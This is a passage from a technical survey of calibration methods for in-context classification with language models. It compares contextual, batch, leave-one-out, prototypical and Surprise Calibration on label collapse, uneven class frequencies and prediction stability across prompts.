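Gundem and colleagues attribute this gain to a reversed boundary, but their coefficients don't quite show that. For "negative" against "very negative", the average slope was −0.19 and the average $b$ was −1.29. With a slope so close to zero, the model's score has little effect on the choice. With these average values, the rule would choose "negative" only when the original log-odds were below −6.8, so it would almost always choose "very negative". The method also averages predictions over several shorter prompts, which improved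 results by itself. When the team fixed the slope at 1 and learned only the offset, the method still beat the other corrections in their comparison. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from using labelled examples and more runs of the model.

More flexible corrections can also fail where a simple shift would not. Prototypical calibration fits a bell-shaped cluster of scores to each class, so the boundary between classes can curve. Zhou and colleagues found that the method didn't identify the right clusters on QNLI.

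A harder test for an offset is a task where the demonstrations contradict the ordinary meaning of the label words. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested this by flipping the labels in the demonstrations, so that positive reviews carried the label "negative". Contextual calibration made almost no difference for Falcon 40B on SST-2 and gave small improvements on two other tasks with LLaMA models of 65 and 70 billion parameters. Large gaps between the label set-ups remained even with the longest prompts. One would expect this if the models' scores still partly follow the usual meaning of the label words, since an offset can't reverse those scores. The researchers give a different but compatible reason, that Zhao and colleagues had already found little gain from calibration by 16 demonstrations, and these prompts were much longer.

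Information that is missing from the label scores may still be present elsewhere in the model. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) measures how much is missing by plotting the distribution of scores for each class and taking the area where the two curves overlap. If the classes are equally common and have score densities $f_+$ and $f_-$, no rule that uses only the score can have a lower error rate than

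$$\frac{1}{2} \int \min\{f_+(s),\, f_-(s)\}\, ds,$$

which is half the overlap. With an overlap of 0.4, at least 20% of the answers will be wrong under any threshold.

The overlap was consistently large for label scores, with or without a correction, and adding demonstrations did little to reduce it. It was much smaller when the researchers used the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes every token's score. Their method averages the hidden states of labelled examples in each class and assigns a new text to the class with the nearest average. Across ten datasets and six models, it beat the strongest correction of the label probabilities by roughly 20%. The method needs access to the model's internals and, in the main tests, 16 labelled examples per class. Someone calibrating with "N/A" and four demonstrations has neither. Still, the result shows that a poor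 ranking of label scores doesn't prove the model has failed to distinguish the texts.

This evidence of heavy overlap seems to conflict with *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning*, where the label scores of GPT-2 XL ranked film reviews almost perfectly. The results probably differ because film reviews with two classes are about the easiest case for label scores, while the overlap study averaged over five datasets, some with more than two classes.

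### Label collapse

Guo and Yuan ran the most direct test of how often subtracting an offset is enough. They looked for label collapse, in which a model gives the same label regardless of the input. They counted a model as collapsed if it gave one label to at least 80% of a balanced set of 200 texts and its accuracy stayed near chance.

The 20 pairs of label words included ordinary task labels, such as "positive" and "negative" or "safe" and "unsafe", and words unrelated to the task, such as "circle" and "square". With eight alternating demonstrations, all five models answered "circle" every time. "Strong" and "weak" was the only pair that worked for all five. For ten of the pairs, the researchers kept the same film reviews and changed only the label words, so the words must account for the differences between those pairs.

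The comparison of corrections used the log-odds from one run, with eight demonstrations, for each of 86 combinations of model and label pair, 45 of which had collapsed.

| Correction | What it subtracts from the log-odds | Collapsed cases rebalanced, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Log-odds on "N/A", MASK and the empty string | 16 |
| Domain-context calibration | Log-odds on random words from the task | 16 |
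| Variant of PMI | Log-odds on the same text without demonstrations | 4 |
| Batch calibration | Mean log-odds over the test texts | 45 |

A case counts as rebalanced if the model gives each label to more than 20% of the texts, which is a generous standard. Subtracting the batch mean rebalanced every case, but it would balance the answers just as well if the scores were random noise, because it puts some scores above zero and some below. Guo and Yuan treat the result as the signature of a bias that doesn't depend on the text, but balance alone can't establish that.

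Accuracy is the better test. Subtracting the batch mean restored it in 36 of the 45 cases, and in 25 of those accuracy reached at least 89%. In the other nine, which are extreme versions of prompt B, the centred scores contained no usable information about the text.

These results separate the two failures. Contextual calibration rebalanced 16 cases, and 15 of them were among the 36 where the batch mean restored accuracy. In the other 21 of those 36, a good offset existed, but the content-free strings gave a poor estimate of it. Poor estimates were therefore a more common problem than lost information, which affected nine cases.

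Changing the content-free input hardly helped. Random words from the task repaired 15 of the 16 cases that the original input had repaired, plus one other. An estimate from a separate set of "null-meaning" texts repaired the same 16. In a selection of 28 cases, 15 had collapsed, and adjusting for label length repaired none of those 15.

The PMI variant did worst. The threshold argument doesn't apply to it because it subtracts a different amount for each text. If a positive review has log-odds of 2.0 with demonstrations and 1.5 without, its corrected score is only 0.5. The subtraction removes the bias that existed without demonstrations, but it also removes the evidence from the review that was already reflected in the model's score. The method of Holtzman and colleagues is less harsh because its domain premise leaves out the text. The PMI variant also broke 5 of the 41 healthy cases, compared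 with 2 for contextual calibration.

### How far the content-free estimate falls short

Contextual calibration rebalanced all seven of the milder collapsed cases but only 9 of the 38 severe ones, in which one label took at least 95% of the answers. In all 38, the content-free strings pointed towards the label that the model was overusing. What varied was the size of the estimate, which Guo and Yuan measure with the prior share:

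$$\text{prior share} = \frac{|\text{log-odds on the content-free input}|}{|\text{mean log-odds on the real texts}|}$$

For prompt A in the example above, this is $0.3 / 1.24 \approx 0.24$, so the offset measured with the content-free input is about a quarter of the average lean.

Among the 38 severe cases, the correction repaired none of the 18 with a prior share below 0.55, five of the 15 with a share between 0.55 and 0.8, and four of the five at 0.8 or above. The cut-offs come from these same 38 cases, so they may not fit other models as well.

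The labels "circle" and "square" show how much the prior share depends on the model. Before the correction, each of these models answered "circle" at least 95% of the time.

| Model | Prior share | "Circle" answers after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.95 | 49% |
| LLaDA-Instruct | 0.83 | 68% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.80 | 100% |
| LLaDA-Base | 0.69 | 100% |
| iLLaDA | 0.61 | 100% |

Even a large prior share can be too small for the correction to change any labels. If the average log-odds is 6 and the prior share is 0.8, the correction subtracts 4.8 and leaves an average of 1.2. A text changes label only if its original score was more than 1.2 below average, and when all the texts have similar scores, none of them is that far below. For the correction to help, the remaining lean has to be small compared with the spread of the scores, which the prior share does not measure.

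The prior share is better for explaining failures than for predicting them, because computing it requires the mean log-odds on real texts, and anyone who has that number can subtract it directly. On a balanced test set, a low prior share means that real texts trigger a bias that "N/A" does not. If most of the texts were truly positive, the mean would be high even without bias, and a low prior share would not show that anything was wrong.

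### More demonstrations and more labels

In some cases, the correction stopped working as demonstrations were added to the prompt. For LLaDA-Base with the labels "positive" and "negative", contextual calibration kept the share of "positive" answers between 56% and 61% with up to 16 demonstrations, but the share had returned to 100% by 24. With the labels "new" and "old", the share of "new" answers after correction fell from 40% at eight demonstrations to 6.5% at 16.

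Guo and Yuan attribute this to the bias from the demonstrations outgrowing the amount that the correction subtracts. This is a little surprising, because the content-free strings follow the same demonstrations, so their scores should show the same bias. Apparently the demonstrations affected the scores of real reviews more than the score of "N/A". For Qwen3.5 with "safe" and "unsafe", however, the correction did little at first but brought the answers close to an even split once the prompt was long. A user who adds demonstrations should therefore recompute the offset and check the balance of the answers again.

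The "new" and "old" results come from a follow-up with three fresh pairs of label words, each matched for length. Of 405 combinations of model, pair and number of demonstrations, 298 had collapsed. As before, correcting with the batch mean rebalanced all of them, but accuracy reached 70% in only 207. The other 91, nearly a third of the collapsed cases, were balanced but less accurate than that.

Contextual calibration almost stopped working with four labels. Guo and Yuan registered their thresholds in advance and had seven models sort AGNews articles into four topics, using 12 sets of label words. They counted a case as collapsed if one label took at least 70% of the answers. Of 894 such cases, contextual calibration repaired 49 (5.5%) and the batch mean repaired 824 (92.2%). These figures again measure how balanced the answers were, not how accurate.

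Part of the reason may be that calibrating four labels requires three correct differences between offsets, while calibrating two requires only one. If the estimated offset is too small for one favoured label, the model can still choose that label every time. The bias before demonstrations was also a poorer guide to collapse with four labels. With two labels, its direction matched the direction of collapse in about three quarters of cases, against 50% by chance. With four, the model collapsed onto the label it had favoured without demonstrations in 33% of cases, against 25% by chance.

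The label words again mattered a great deal. When the four topics were named "north", "south", "east" and "west", the three LLaDA models collapsed onto "west" in all 45 of their tests with 12 or more demonstrations. With "world", "sports", "business" and "technology", LLaDA-Base and Llama 3 never collapsed in 15 tests each, Qwen3.5 collapsed in three, and LLaDA-Instruct collapsed in eight. Natural label words therefore reduce the risk but do not remove it.

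### How far these results carry over

The overall repair rates include prompts that label film reviews "circle" and "square", which most people building a classifier would not use. Contextual calibration succeeded with "positive" and "negative", which suggests that it would fail less often on sensible prompts than the overall rates indicate. The rates also cover only cases where the label scores are read once. The correction worked far less often when applied while a diffusion model was writing its answer.

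The balanced test sets favour any method that evens out the answers, but evening them out would do harm where the true classes are uneven. Each pair of label words also came with one fixed set of demonstration texts. When the researchers swapped in a new set for 16 of the four-label tests, 15 kept the same status, which suggests that the choice of texts mattered less than the label words.

All the models had at most nine billion parameters. Patel and colleagues found severe bias in larger models with ordinary labels when they asked for written verdicts on computer logs without giving any examples. In two balanced sets, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 92.0% of the excerpts from a supercomputer as anomalies and 11.3% of those from a distributed file system. Llama 3.1 70B leaned the same way as Claude on all four sets, towards "anomaly" on two and away from it on the other two. The direction of the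 bias may therefore depend more on the data than on the model, although each model had only one run. Nobody tested an offset on these two models.

Information can also go missing before the model reads anything. In the file-system logs, each label applies to a whole block of data, whose entries can be scattered through the file, but each test excerpt held only five consecutive lines. Some excerpts probably left out the lines that made a block anomalous. With every prompt, the two smaller models, Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral Small, had F1 scores of at most 0.687 on this set, compared with 0.67 for flagging every excerpt as anomalous.

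## Estimating the offset from real inputs

In Guo and Yuan's experiments, content-free strings usually revealed which label the model was biased towards but underestimated the bias. The alternative is to measure the bias on real inputs, which also trigger any bias that comes from the task's own vocabulary. But real inputs also contain evidence about their labels, which a good method has to keep out of the offset.

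### Batch calibration

Zhou and colleagues replace the content-free prediction with an average over a batch of unlabelled test inputs:

1. Run the prompt on all $M$ inputs as usual and store each label's log-probability.
2. Average the stored values for each label.
3. Subtract these averages from every input's log-probabilities and predict the label with the highest result.

In symbols,

$$\hat y_i = \arg\max_{y} \left[ \log \hat p_y(x_i) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \hat p_y(x_j) \right]$$

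With two labels, this subtracts the batch's mean log-odds from each input's log-odds. The paper also describes the correction as dividing by the average probability, which gives a slightly different offset because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. The experiments used averaged log-probabilities.

The batch mean of the log-odds is $b$ plus the average of $s$, where $b$ is the prompt's contribution and $s$ is the text's, as before. If the two classes are equally common and their evidence is equally strong, the average of $s$ is zero, so subtracting the batch mean removes exactly $b$. This method doesn't use a content-free string, so it avoids the matching "N/A"s that cause trouble on QNLI. It also needs no extra model calls, since the user has to run the test inputs anyway.

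If the inputs arrive in small groups, the user can keep a running estimate. After $n$ groups with an average of $\bar p^{(n)}$, a new group with an average of $\hat p^{(n+1)}$ updates it to

$$\bar p^{(n+1)} = \frac{n}{n+1}\, \bar p^{(n)} + \frac{1}{n+1}\, \hat p^{(n+1)}$$

This is the plain average of all groups so far, so the first inputs get a rougher correction than later ones.

The main experiments covered 13 tasks with three sizes of PaLM 2. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent. The columns for the small and large models with demonstrations are averages over five demonstration sets, and the other two columns are from single runs.

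| Correction | Small, no demonstrations | Small, one per class | Medium, one per class | Large, one per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 66.2 | 67.6 | 75.2 |
| Contextual calibration | 59.4 | 62.4 | 71.2 | 77.8 |
| Domain-context calibration | 58.9 | 65.0 | 67.6 | 76.9 |
| Prototypical calibration | 52.2 | 67.7 | 64.7 | 76.1 |
| Batch calibration | 64.1 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 81.1 |

Batch calibration has the highest average in every column. With demonstrations, it improved on the uncorrected small model by 8.2 points and on the uncorrected large model by 5.9. On QNLI, it raised the large model from 64.7% to 87.9%, while neither content-free method got above 70%.

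The choice of tasks favours estimating the offset from real inputs, though. Twelve of the 13 tasks have inputs with two or more parts, where content-free strings work worst. On SST-2, the only task with a single text, contextual calibration did as well as the estimate from real inputs. With the small model it scored 95.5% against 95.4%, and with the large model both methods scored 95.8%.

Zhou and colleagues found that a batch of about ten unlabelled inputs was enough for strong performance with the small model, but I would be wary of relying on so few.

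Even when the two classes are equally common, about a third of random batches of ten contain at least seven inputs from one class. The mean of such a batch includes some of the evidence for that class.

When labelled data is available, Zhou and colleagues subtract the batch mean multiplied by a strength $\gamma$. A strength of 0 means no correction, and 1 is ordinary batch calibration. They try values between −5 and 5 and keep the one with the highest accuracy on 128 labelled examples per class. For the small model, this raised average accuracy over the 13 tasks from 74.3% to 75.3%. CB gained 8.9 points and the paraphrase task MRPC gained 5.7, but five tasks lost between 0.1 and 1.8 points. When a task has two labels, some value of $\gamma$ turns the batch mean into almost any offset, so choosing $\gamma$ amounts to choosing a threshold from labelled data. When a task has more labels, $\gamma$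 can only scale all the offsets up or down together.

The method also works for images, where a content-free input is hard to define. It improved the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images to written labels, by 12% on average across three image tasks.

### When one class dominates the batch

The main danger is that subtracting the batch mean can introduce errors when the classes are unbalanced. Suppose a batch holds 90 positive reviews and 10 negative ones, and the uncorrected model classifies all of them correctly. Half of the positive reviews have log-odds of 3.0, the other half have 1.0, and the negative reviews have $-2.0$. The mean log-odds is $(45 \times 3.0 + 45 \times 1.0 - 10 \times 2.0)/100 = 1.6$, so subtracting it would misclassify the 45 positive reviews with log-odds of 1.0.

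| True class | Reviews | Log-odds | After subtracting 1.6 | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 45 | 3.0 | 1.4 | Positive |
| Positive | 45 | 1.0 | −0.6 | Negative |
| Negative | 10 | −2.0 | −3.6 | Negative |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 55%. The mean was high because most of the reviews really were positive, but batch calibration corrected for it as if it were bias. Averaging probabilities instead doesn't help, because the threshold is then at a log-odds of about 1.2, still above 1.0.

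A content-free estimate avoids this error because "N/A" gets the same score whether the batch holds 90 positive reviews or 10. It can still be wrong for other reasons, though any offset between −2.0 and 1.0 leaves every answer correct in this example.

A user who knows the true class frequencies can correct the error by adding the log of their ratio to every review's log-odds. For shares of 90% and 10%, this adds $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, which lowers the threshold from 1.6 to −0.6 and makes all 100 answers correct again. The labelled version of batch calibration would also avoid the error, because any strength from 0 to 0.6 keeps the threshold below 1.0.

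The PaLM 2 results show signs of this problem. With no demonstrations, batch calibration clearly lowered the small model's accuracy on CB (by 17.9 points), MRPC (4.2), the duplicate-question task QQP (4.0) and the yes-or-no task BoolQ (2.5). These are the only four of the 13 tasks with clearly uneven classes. About two thirds of MRPC's sentence pairs, for example, are paraphrases. With one demonstration per class, batch calibration raised the same model's accuracy on all four, presumably because there was a larger bias to remove.

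*AnyJev Technical Report* found a similar contrast on newer models. Its system keeps a running mean of past predictions for each question and each order of the answer options, and removes three quarters of the estimated offset. On three tasks with 300 test items each, this raised mean accuracy by 0.7 to 2.9 points. On 46,320 decisions from the public collection BEV Decision Mix, the same correction lowered accuracy by 3.0 points for Qwen3.5 9B and 2.0 points for Qwen3 32B. Uneven class frequencies may be the cause, but the report doesn't test this.

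Predictions also depend on which other inputs are in the batch. Suppose that in every batch, half the positive reviews score 1.0, half score 3.0, and all negative reviews score −2.0. If a share $\pi$ of the batch is positive, the mean log-odds is $4\pi - 2$. With the same prompt, a review that scores 1.0 is labeled Positive in a balanced batch, where the mean is 0, but Negative once more than three quarters of the batch is positive. Someone who can add many inputs to the batch could therefore change the labels of other people's inputs.

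### Leave-one-out calibration

One way to keep class frequencies out of the offset is to average within each class first. In the invented batch, the positive reviews average 2.0 and the negative ones −2.0, so the mean of the two class averages is 0 and no answer changes. This requires labels, but a few-shot prompt already contains some. *Beyond Performance* uses them in a method called leave-one-out calibration:

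1. Remove one demonstration from the prompt and leave the others in their original order.
2. Use the removed text as the test input and store the label probabilities.
3. Repeat for every demonstration.
4. Average the stored probabilities within each true class, then average the class averages.
5. Divide later predictions by the result, as in contextual calibration.

Step 1 matters because a model that can still see the demonstration's answer may simply copy it. With $K$ labels, the estimate is

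$$\hat p_y = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|D_\ell|} \sum_{i \in D_\ell} P(y \mid x^i, C_{-i})$$

where $D_\ell$ is the set of demonstrations with label $\ell$ and $C_{-i}$ is the prompt without demonstration $i$. Suppose a prompt has six positive and two negative demonstrations, and the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.9 on each positive text and 0.5 on each negative one. A plain average puts the threshold at 0.8. Averaging by class puts it at 0.7, halfway between the two groups.

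The researchers tested this on the 279 tasks and ten models described earlier. With 8 or 16 demonstrations, leave-one-out calibration beat both content-free methods by a wide margin in performance and on both measures of bias. The improvement over no correction was especially large for instruction-tuned models. The method performed nearly as well as fine-tuning, with less bias, but accuracy still differed considerably between classes.

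The method needs enough demonstrations. With four, it often only matched the next-best calibration method, likely because removing a demonstration changes the bias being measured. Removing one positive text from eight balanced demonstrations leaves three positives and four negatives, a mild imbalance, but removing one from two leaves only the opposite label. Averaging by class cancels this effect if it is equally strong in both directions. A class with no demonstrations has no average, so the method can't be used for most tasks with dozens of labels.

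### Prototypical calibration

Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, try to recover the classes without labels. They fit one bell-shaped cluster of scores per class:

1. Run the prompt on a set of unlabelled texts and record the log-probabilities of the $N$ labels as a point with $N$ coordinates.
2. Fit $N$ Gaussian clusters to the points, each with its own centre, shape and weight. The fitting algorithm alternates between assigning points to clusters and updating the clusters.
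3. Match clusters to labels so that the sum of each cluster's average log-probability for its own label is as high as possible.
4. Repeat the fit from 100 random starting points and keep the one with the highest sum.
5. Give each test input the label of the cluster under which its scores are most likely, ignoring the cluster weights.

The last step, dropping the cluster weights, removes most of the influence of class frequencies, because each weight reflects how many of the unlabelled texts fell into that cluster. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2 XL on SST-2 and on classifying sentences as subjective or objective. The method worked best with balanced sets of unlabelled texts, but it beat contextual calibration even with extremely unbalanced ones.

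Across nine datasets and five models, prototypical calibration improved accuracy by an average of 13 points over no correction and 6 points over contextual calibration. The gains were smaller for Bloom, the largest model at 176 billion parameters. With four demonstrations, Bloom's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.9% with contextual calibration and to 78.5% with prototypical calibration. GPT-2 XL gained nothing on RTE, and Han and colleagues concluded that its outputs on that dataset didn't separate the classes.

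The fit is the weak point because different starting points lead to different clusters. In the invented batch, the tightest grouping by squared distance puts the 45 reviews at 3.0 in one cluster and everything else in the other, so half the positive reviews end up with the negatives. Choosing the fit with the highest matching score in step 3 avoids this mistake, since the wrong grouping scores −1.15 and the right one −0.31. In a real test of GPT-J on DBPedia with eight demonstrations, picking the fit with the highest matching score gave 95.1% accuracy, while picking the one that best explained the data gave 83.8%.

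The method was much less reliable on PaLM 2. On BoolQ, it lowered the large model's accuracy from 90.0% to 64.4%, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points across sets of demonstrations. On RTE, however, it beat every other correction. Han and colleagues got acceptable results from a few texts on three two-class tasks, but Zhou and colleagues found that performance stabilised only with more than 500. Zhou and colleagues' later tests used harder tasks, on which the clusters probably overlap more.

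### Surprise Calibration

Batch calibration estimates a single offset for a fixed prompt. If a system retrieves new demonstrations for every query, each query has its own prompt, and the batch mean mixes their offsets. Tan and colleagues instead predict each query's offset from how the model responds to that query's demonstrations.

A language model reads a prompt from left to right, so at the end of a demonstration's text it computes probabilities for the label that comes next. The user can read these probabilities without an extra run. The surprise of the label is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. A demonstration labelled Positive should move the model's later answers towards Positive, and the hypothesis is that an unexpected label moves them further.

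For demonstration $j$ with text $e_j$ and label $y_j$, the method records one number per label:

$$s_{j,c} = \begin{cases} -\log p(c \mid e_j, D_{j-1}) & \text{if } c = y_j \\ \;\;\,\log p(c \mid e_j, D_{j-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $D_{j-1}$ stands for the earlier demonstrations. If the model gave "Positive" a probability of 0.2 before reading that label, the entries are 1.61 for Positive and −0.22 for Negative. A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, reads these numbers in order and outputs an adjustment $a_y$ for each label. The corrected score is

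$$\log \hat q_y = \log \hat p_y + a_y$$

Training adjusts the network so that the corrected scores predict the right labels on a set of labelled queries. After training, each test query takes one run of the model.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5 with three demonstrations per query, chosen by word overlap. The table gives the average change in accuracy over eight datasets, in percentage points.

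| Correction | Labelled data | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-free strings, for each query | None | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| Batch calibration, one offset for all queries | None | +2.4 | +1.4 |
| Batch calibration, five inputs per class for each query | Ten or more examples | +1.9 | +1.4 |
| Linear probe calibration, one fixed correction | Training set | +2.7 | +2.2 |
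| Surprise Calibration | Training set | +4.6 | +3.5 |

Surprise Calibration beat linear probe calibration by 1.9 points on the smaller model and 1.3 on the larger. This is the fairest comparison because both methods learned from the same number of labelled examples. Estimating a separate batch offset for each query did no better than using one offset for all queries, perhaps because estimates from so few inputs are noisy.

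It is less clear that surprise itself causes the gains. In one test, Tan and colleagues kept only the sign of each entry, which gives the network the order of the labels but not how expected they were. Accuracy fell by less than one point on SST-2, MRPC and QNLI, and rose by 0.7 points on MNLI. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning how the order of labels affects the bias.

The method also does worse with very few demonstrations. On SST-2, the smaller model lost 2.0 points with one demonstration and 2.3 with two. On four of the harder datasets, the method's average lead over batch calibration was only 0.5 points with 10 demonstrations and 0.9 with 15.

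### Single inputs and changing class frequencies

A service that must answer each query as it arrives has no batch to average. Guo and Yuan call batch calibration transductive, meaning that it uses the test inputs to make predictions, and they recommend it for locating bias rather than for fixing a deployed system. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) also lists the need for a batch of test inputs as a constraint on several calibration methods.

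The user can avoid this constraint by running the prompt once, in advance, on a stored set of past inputs and estimating the offset from the results. Past inputs can be used because the bias belongs to the prompt. The resulting offset works for single queries and doesn't depend on which other queries are being answered. If the stored inputs have labels, averaging by class also removes the effect of their class frequencies.

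When no inputs have been stored, leave-one-out or contextual calibration can supply an offset for the first query. A running estimate could then start from that value, weighted as if it were the mean of a fixed number of inputs. For example, if "N/A" has log-odds of 0.5 and counts as 20 inputs, then after 80 real inputs with a mean of 1.0, the offset is $(20 \times 0.5 + 80 \times 1.0)/100 = 0.9$. The starting value reduces the effect of the first few real inputs, but its protection against uneven classes fades as more inputs arrive.

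A change in class frequencies is a reason to stop updating the estimate. If the share of positive reviews in the invented example rises from 50% to 90%, the mean log-odds rises from 0 to 1.6 even though the prompt's bias has not changed. A running mean gradually adds this shift to the offset, and does so faster if it gives old inputs less weight. It is safer to keep the stored offset and, if the new frequencies are known, add their logarithms separately.

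The offset needs a new estimate when the prompt, the model or the kind of text changes. Unlabelled scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the mean score moved because positive reviews became more common or because new vocabulary triggered a bias. A small labelled sample can distinguish these causes, because a change in class frequencies leaves the average score within each class roughly unchanged.

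### The methods compared

The call counts below are for one fixed prompt and exclude the run that each test input needs anyway.

| Method | Data needed | Extra model calls | Assumption | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | None | 3 | Meaningless strings trigger the same bias as real texts | Offset too small, or misleading when inputs have two parts |
| Domain-context calibration | About 50 unlabelled texts | 20 | Scrambled texts favour no label | Scrambled parts seem related by accident |
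| Batch calibration | A batch of unlabelled inputs | None if the batch is the test set | Classes are about equally common | Treats a common class as bias |
| Batch calibration with learned strength | The same, plus labelled examples | One per labelled example | Labelled examples resemble the test inputs | One multiplier can't correct several labels separately |
| Leave-one-out calibration | The prompt's own demonstrations | One per demonstration | Removing one demonstration barely changes the bias | Too few demonstrations, or none for some class |
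| Prototypical calibration | Unlabelled inputs, sometimes over 500 | None if they are the test set | Each class forms one bell-shaped cluster | Clusters don't match the classes |
| Surprise Calibration | A labelled training set | One per training example | Reactions to demonstrations predict the offset | Can lower accuracy with one or two demonstrations |

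## Whether predictions become stable across prompts

A correction can raise a classifier's accuracy even if its answers still change whenever someone rewrites the prompt. Most studies of this problem measure how much accuracy varies between prompts, and the corrections reduced that variation in many tests but not all. Very few studies count how often individual answers change. One of them found that contextual calibration did not make these changes less frequent.

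### Three measures of stability

Researchers usually measure stability by running the same test set under several prompts and reporting the standard deviation of accuracy. Spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. The flip rate is the share of test inputs whose predicted label changes when the prompt changes.

The spread between the highest and lowest accuracy grows with the number of prompts. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the expected spread is about 2.3 standard deviations for five prompts, 3.1 for ten and 3.7 for twenty, so two spreads are comparable only if they cover the same number of prompts. A flip rate also grows with the number of prompts if it counts an input as flipped when any of the prompts changes its label.

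The standard deviation and the spread compare totals, so they can miss disagreements about individual inputs. Suppose two prompts classify the same 100 reviews as positive or negative:

| | Prompt B right | Prompt B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A right | 60 | 20 |
| Prompt A wrong | 20 | 0 |

Both prompts are 80% accurate, so the standard deviation and the spread of accuracy are zero. But the prompts produce different answers for 40 of the 100 reviews, a flip rate of 40%. With two labels, the flip rate is the sum of the two cells where only one prompt is right, and the accuracy gap is the difference between them. The flip rate is therefore never smaller than the accuracy gap and can be much larger. With three or more labels, prompts can also disagree by producing two different wrong answers, which doesn't affect accuracy.

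Measures based on accuracy can also fail to show an improvement. If, on the same 100 reviews, prompt A leans towards Positive and gets 20 negative reviews wrong, while prompt B leans towards Negative and gets 20 positive reviews wrong, a good offset for each prompt could correct all 40 errors. The flip rate would fall from 40% to zero, but the standard deviation and spread of accuracy across the prompts would be zero before and after.

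All three measures should be reported with accuracy, because a classifier that answers Positive to everything under every prompt scores a perfect zero on each. The flip rate has the practical advantage of needing no labelled data, so anyone can measure it by running a few hundred texts through two versions of a prompt and counting the changed answers.

### When an offset makes two prompts agree

Suppose prompts 1 and 2 differ only in their bias, so that they give a text $x$ log-odds of $s(x) + b_1$ and $s(x) + b_2$. Without a correction, they disagree about every text whose $s(x)$ lies between $-b_1$ and $-b_2$. With contextual calibration, the content-free input contributes some meaning of its own, $e_1$ under prompt 1 and $e_2$ under prompt 2. The corrected scores are

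$$s(x) - e_1 \quad \text{and} \quad s(x) - e_2,$$

and the prompts disagree about every text whose $s(x)$ lies between $e_1$ and $e_2$.

Agreement therefore depends on the difference between the two errors. If "N/A" reads as an equally strong complaint under both prompts, the corrected prompts agree on every text, although both are biased. If the errors differ, the correction can increase disagreement. For example, with $b_1 = 1.0$ and $b_2 = 0.6$, the uncorrected prompts disagree over a range of 0.4 in log-odds, but with $e_1 = 0.5$ and $e_2 = -0.3$, the corrected prompts disagree over a range of 0.8.

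Batch calibration does better under the same assumption. If both prompts run on the same batch, each correction subtracts the batch's average $s$ along with the prompt's bias. Both prompts then have the score $s(x) - \bar s$ and give the same prediction for every text. If one class dominates the batch and $\bar s$ is a bad threshold, the predictions still match, but they include the same errors.

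Real prompts also produce different rankings of the texts, and no offset can remove the resulting disagreements. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much of the instability an offset removes.

### How GPT-3's accuracy varied in 2021

In their main test, Zhao and colleagues also reported the standard deviation of accuracy over the five sets of demonstrations. With four demonstrations per set, contextual calibration lowered it from 10.9 percentage points to 1.3 on AGNews for the largest GPT-3 model, but raised it from 11.5 to 13.2 on TREC for the smallest.

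These two results are typical of their models. The table summarises 18 comparisons for each model, covering the six classification tasks with one, four and eight demonstrations. The averages are calculated from the published standard deviations.

| GPT-3 model | Average standard deviation before | After | Comparisons in which it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | 7.5 | 6.7 | 8 of 18 |
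| 175 billion parameters | 6.6 | 3.5 | 16 of 18 |

The correction roughly halved the variation for the large model and did little for the small one. Across all 66 comparisons, including the fact-retrieval and copying tasks, the standard deviation fell in 39, rose in 25 and stayed the same in 2. The paper states that the correction never increased the variation by much, and the largest rise was 4.0 points. A standard deviation estimated from five sets is itself uncertain by about a third, so many of the small changes in either direction mean little, but the fall for the large model is too consistent to be chance.

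In some cases, the classifier improved even though the standard deviation of its accuracy rose. On SST-2 with eight demonstrations, the small model's standard deviation rose from 4.3 to 5.5 while its accuracy rose by 28 points. On RTE with four demonstrations, the standard deviation rose from 1.4 to 4.7, but the uncorrected model had been consistently worse than guessing, and accuracy varies little when a model gives nearly the same answer to every input.

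A fall in variance across prompts can also be misleading, because accuracy has less room to vary as it nears 100%. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues studied 132,000 prompt variants and found that higher average performance goes with lower variance. When a correction raises accuracy a lot, some of the added stability may come from the higher accuracy itself.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the prompt format while keeping the demonstrations fixed. They used the 15 templates for SST-2 and 15 paraphrases for each of three LAMA relations (place of birth, place of death and the location of a company's headquarters). Contextual calibration raised the average and the worst accuracy on both datasets. They report lower variance across formats for SST-2 only.

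Stability also means that adding a demonstration should not make the model worse. The paper reports that the correction removed three of the four drops in accuracy between no demonstrations and one, but its results table shows a smaller improvement. The small model's accuracy dropped on four classification tasks, and the correction eliminated only the drop on DBPedia. The drop shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6 on AGNews and from 6.7 to 2.0 on TREC, but grew from 10.8 to 17.0 on CB.

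*Calibrate Before Use* concludes that contextual calibration "does not eliminate the need to engineer prompts" but reduces it, because the accuracies of the best, average and worst prompts become higher and closer together. The paper's results for the large model fit this conclusion. But all of these results measure accuracy, and they don't show whether different prompts gave the same answers to the same texts after calibration.

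### Contextual calibration over random templates

Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, ran a broader test of the original method. They varied how each template introduced the text, how it introduced the label, and which two separators it used. This gave 216 possible templates for SST-2 and 168 each for DBPedia, AGNews and TREC. They kept the label words the same, so the test leaves out one of the largest sources of bias. For each model they drew ten random templates and, when the prompt had demonstrations, combined them with three random sets.

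They compared contextual calibration with plain label probabilities and with channel prompting, which uses the probability of the text given each label rather than each label given the text. The table shows the percentage of combinations of model and number of demonstrations (none or two) in which each method came first.

| | SST-2 | DBPedia | AGNews | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest mean accuracy** | | | | |
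| No correction | 37.5 | 5.0 | 32.5 | 25.0 |
| Contextual calibration | 30.0 | 82.5 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
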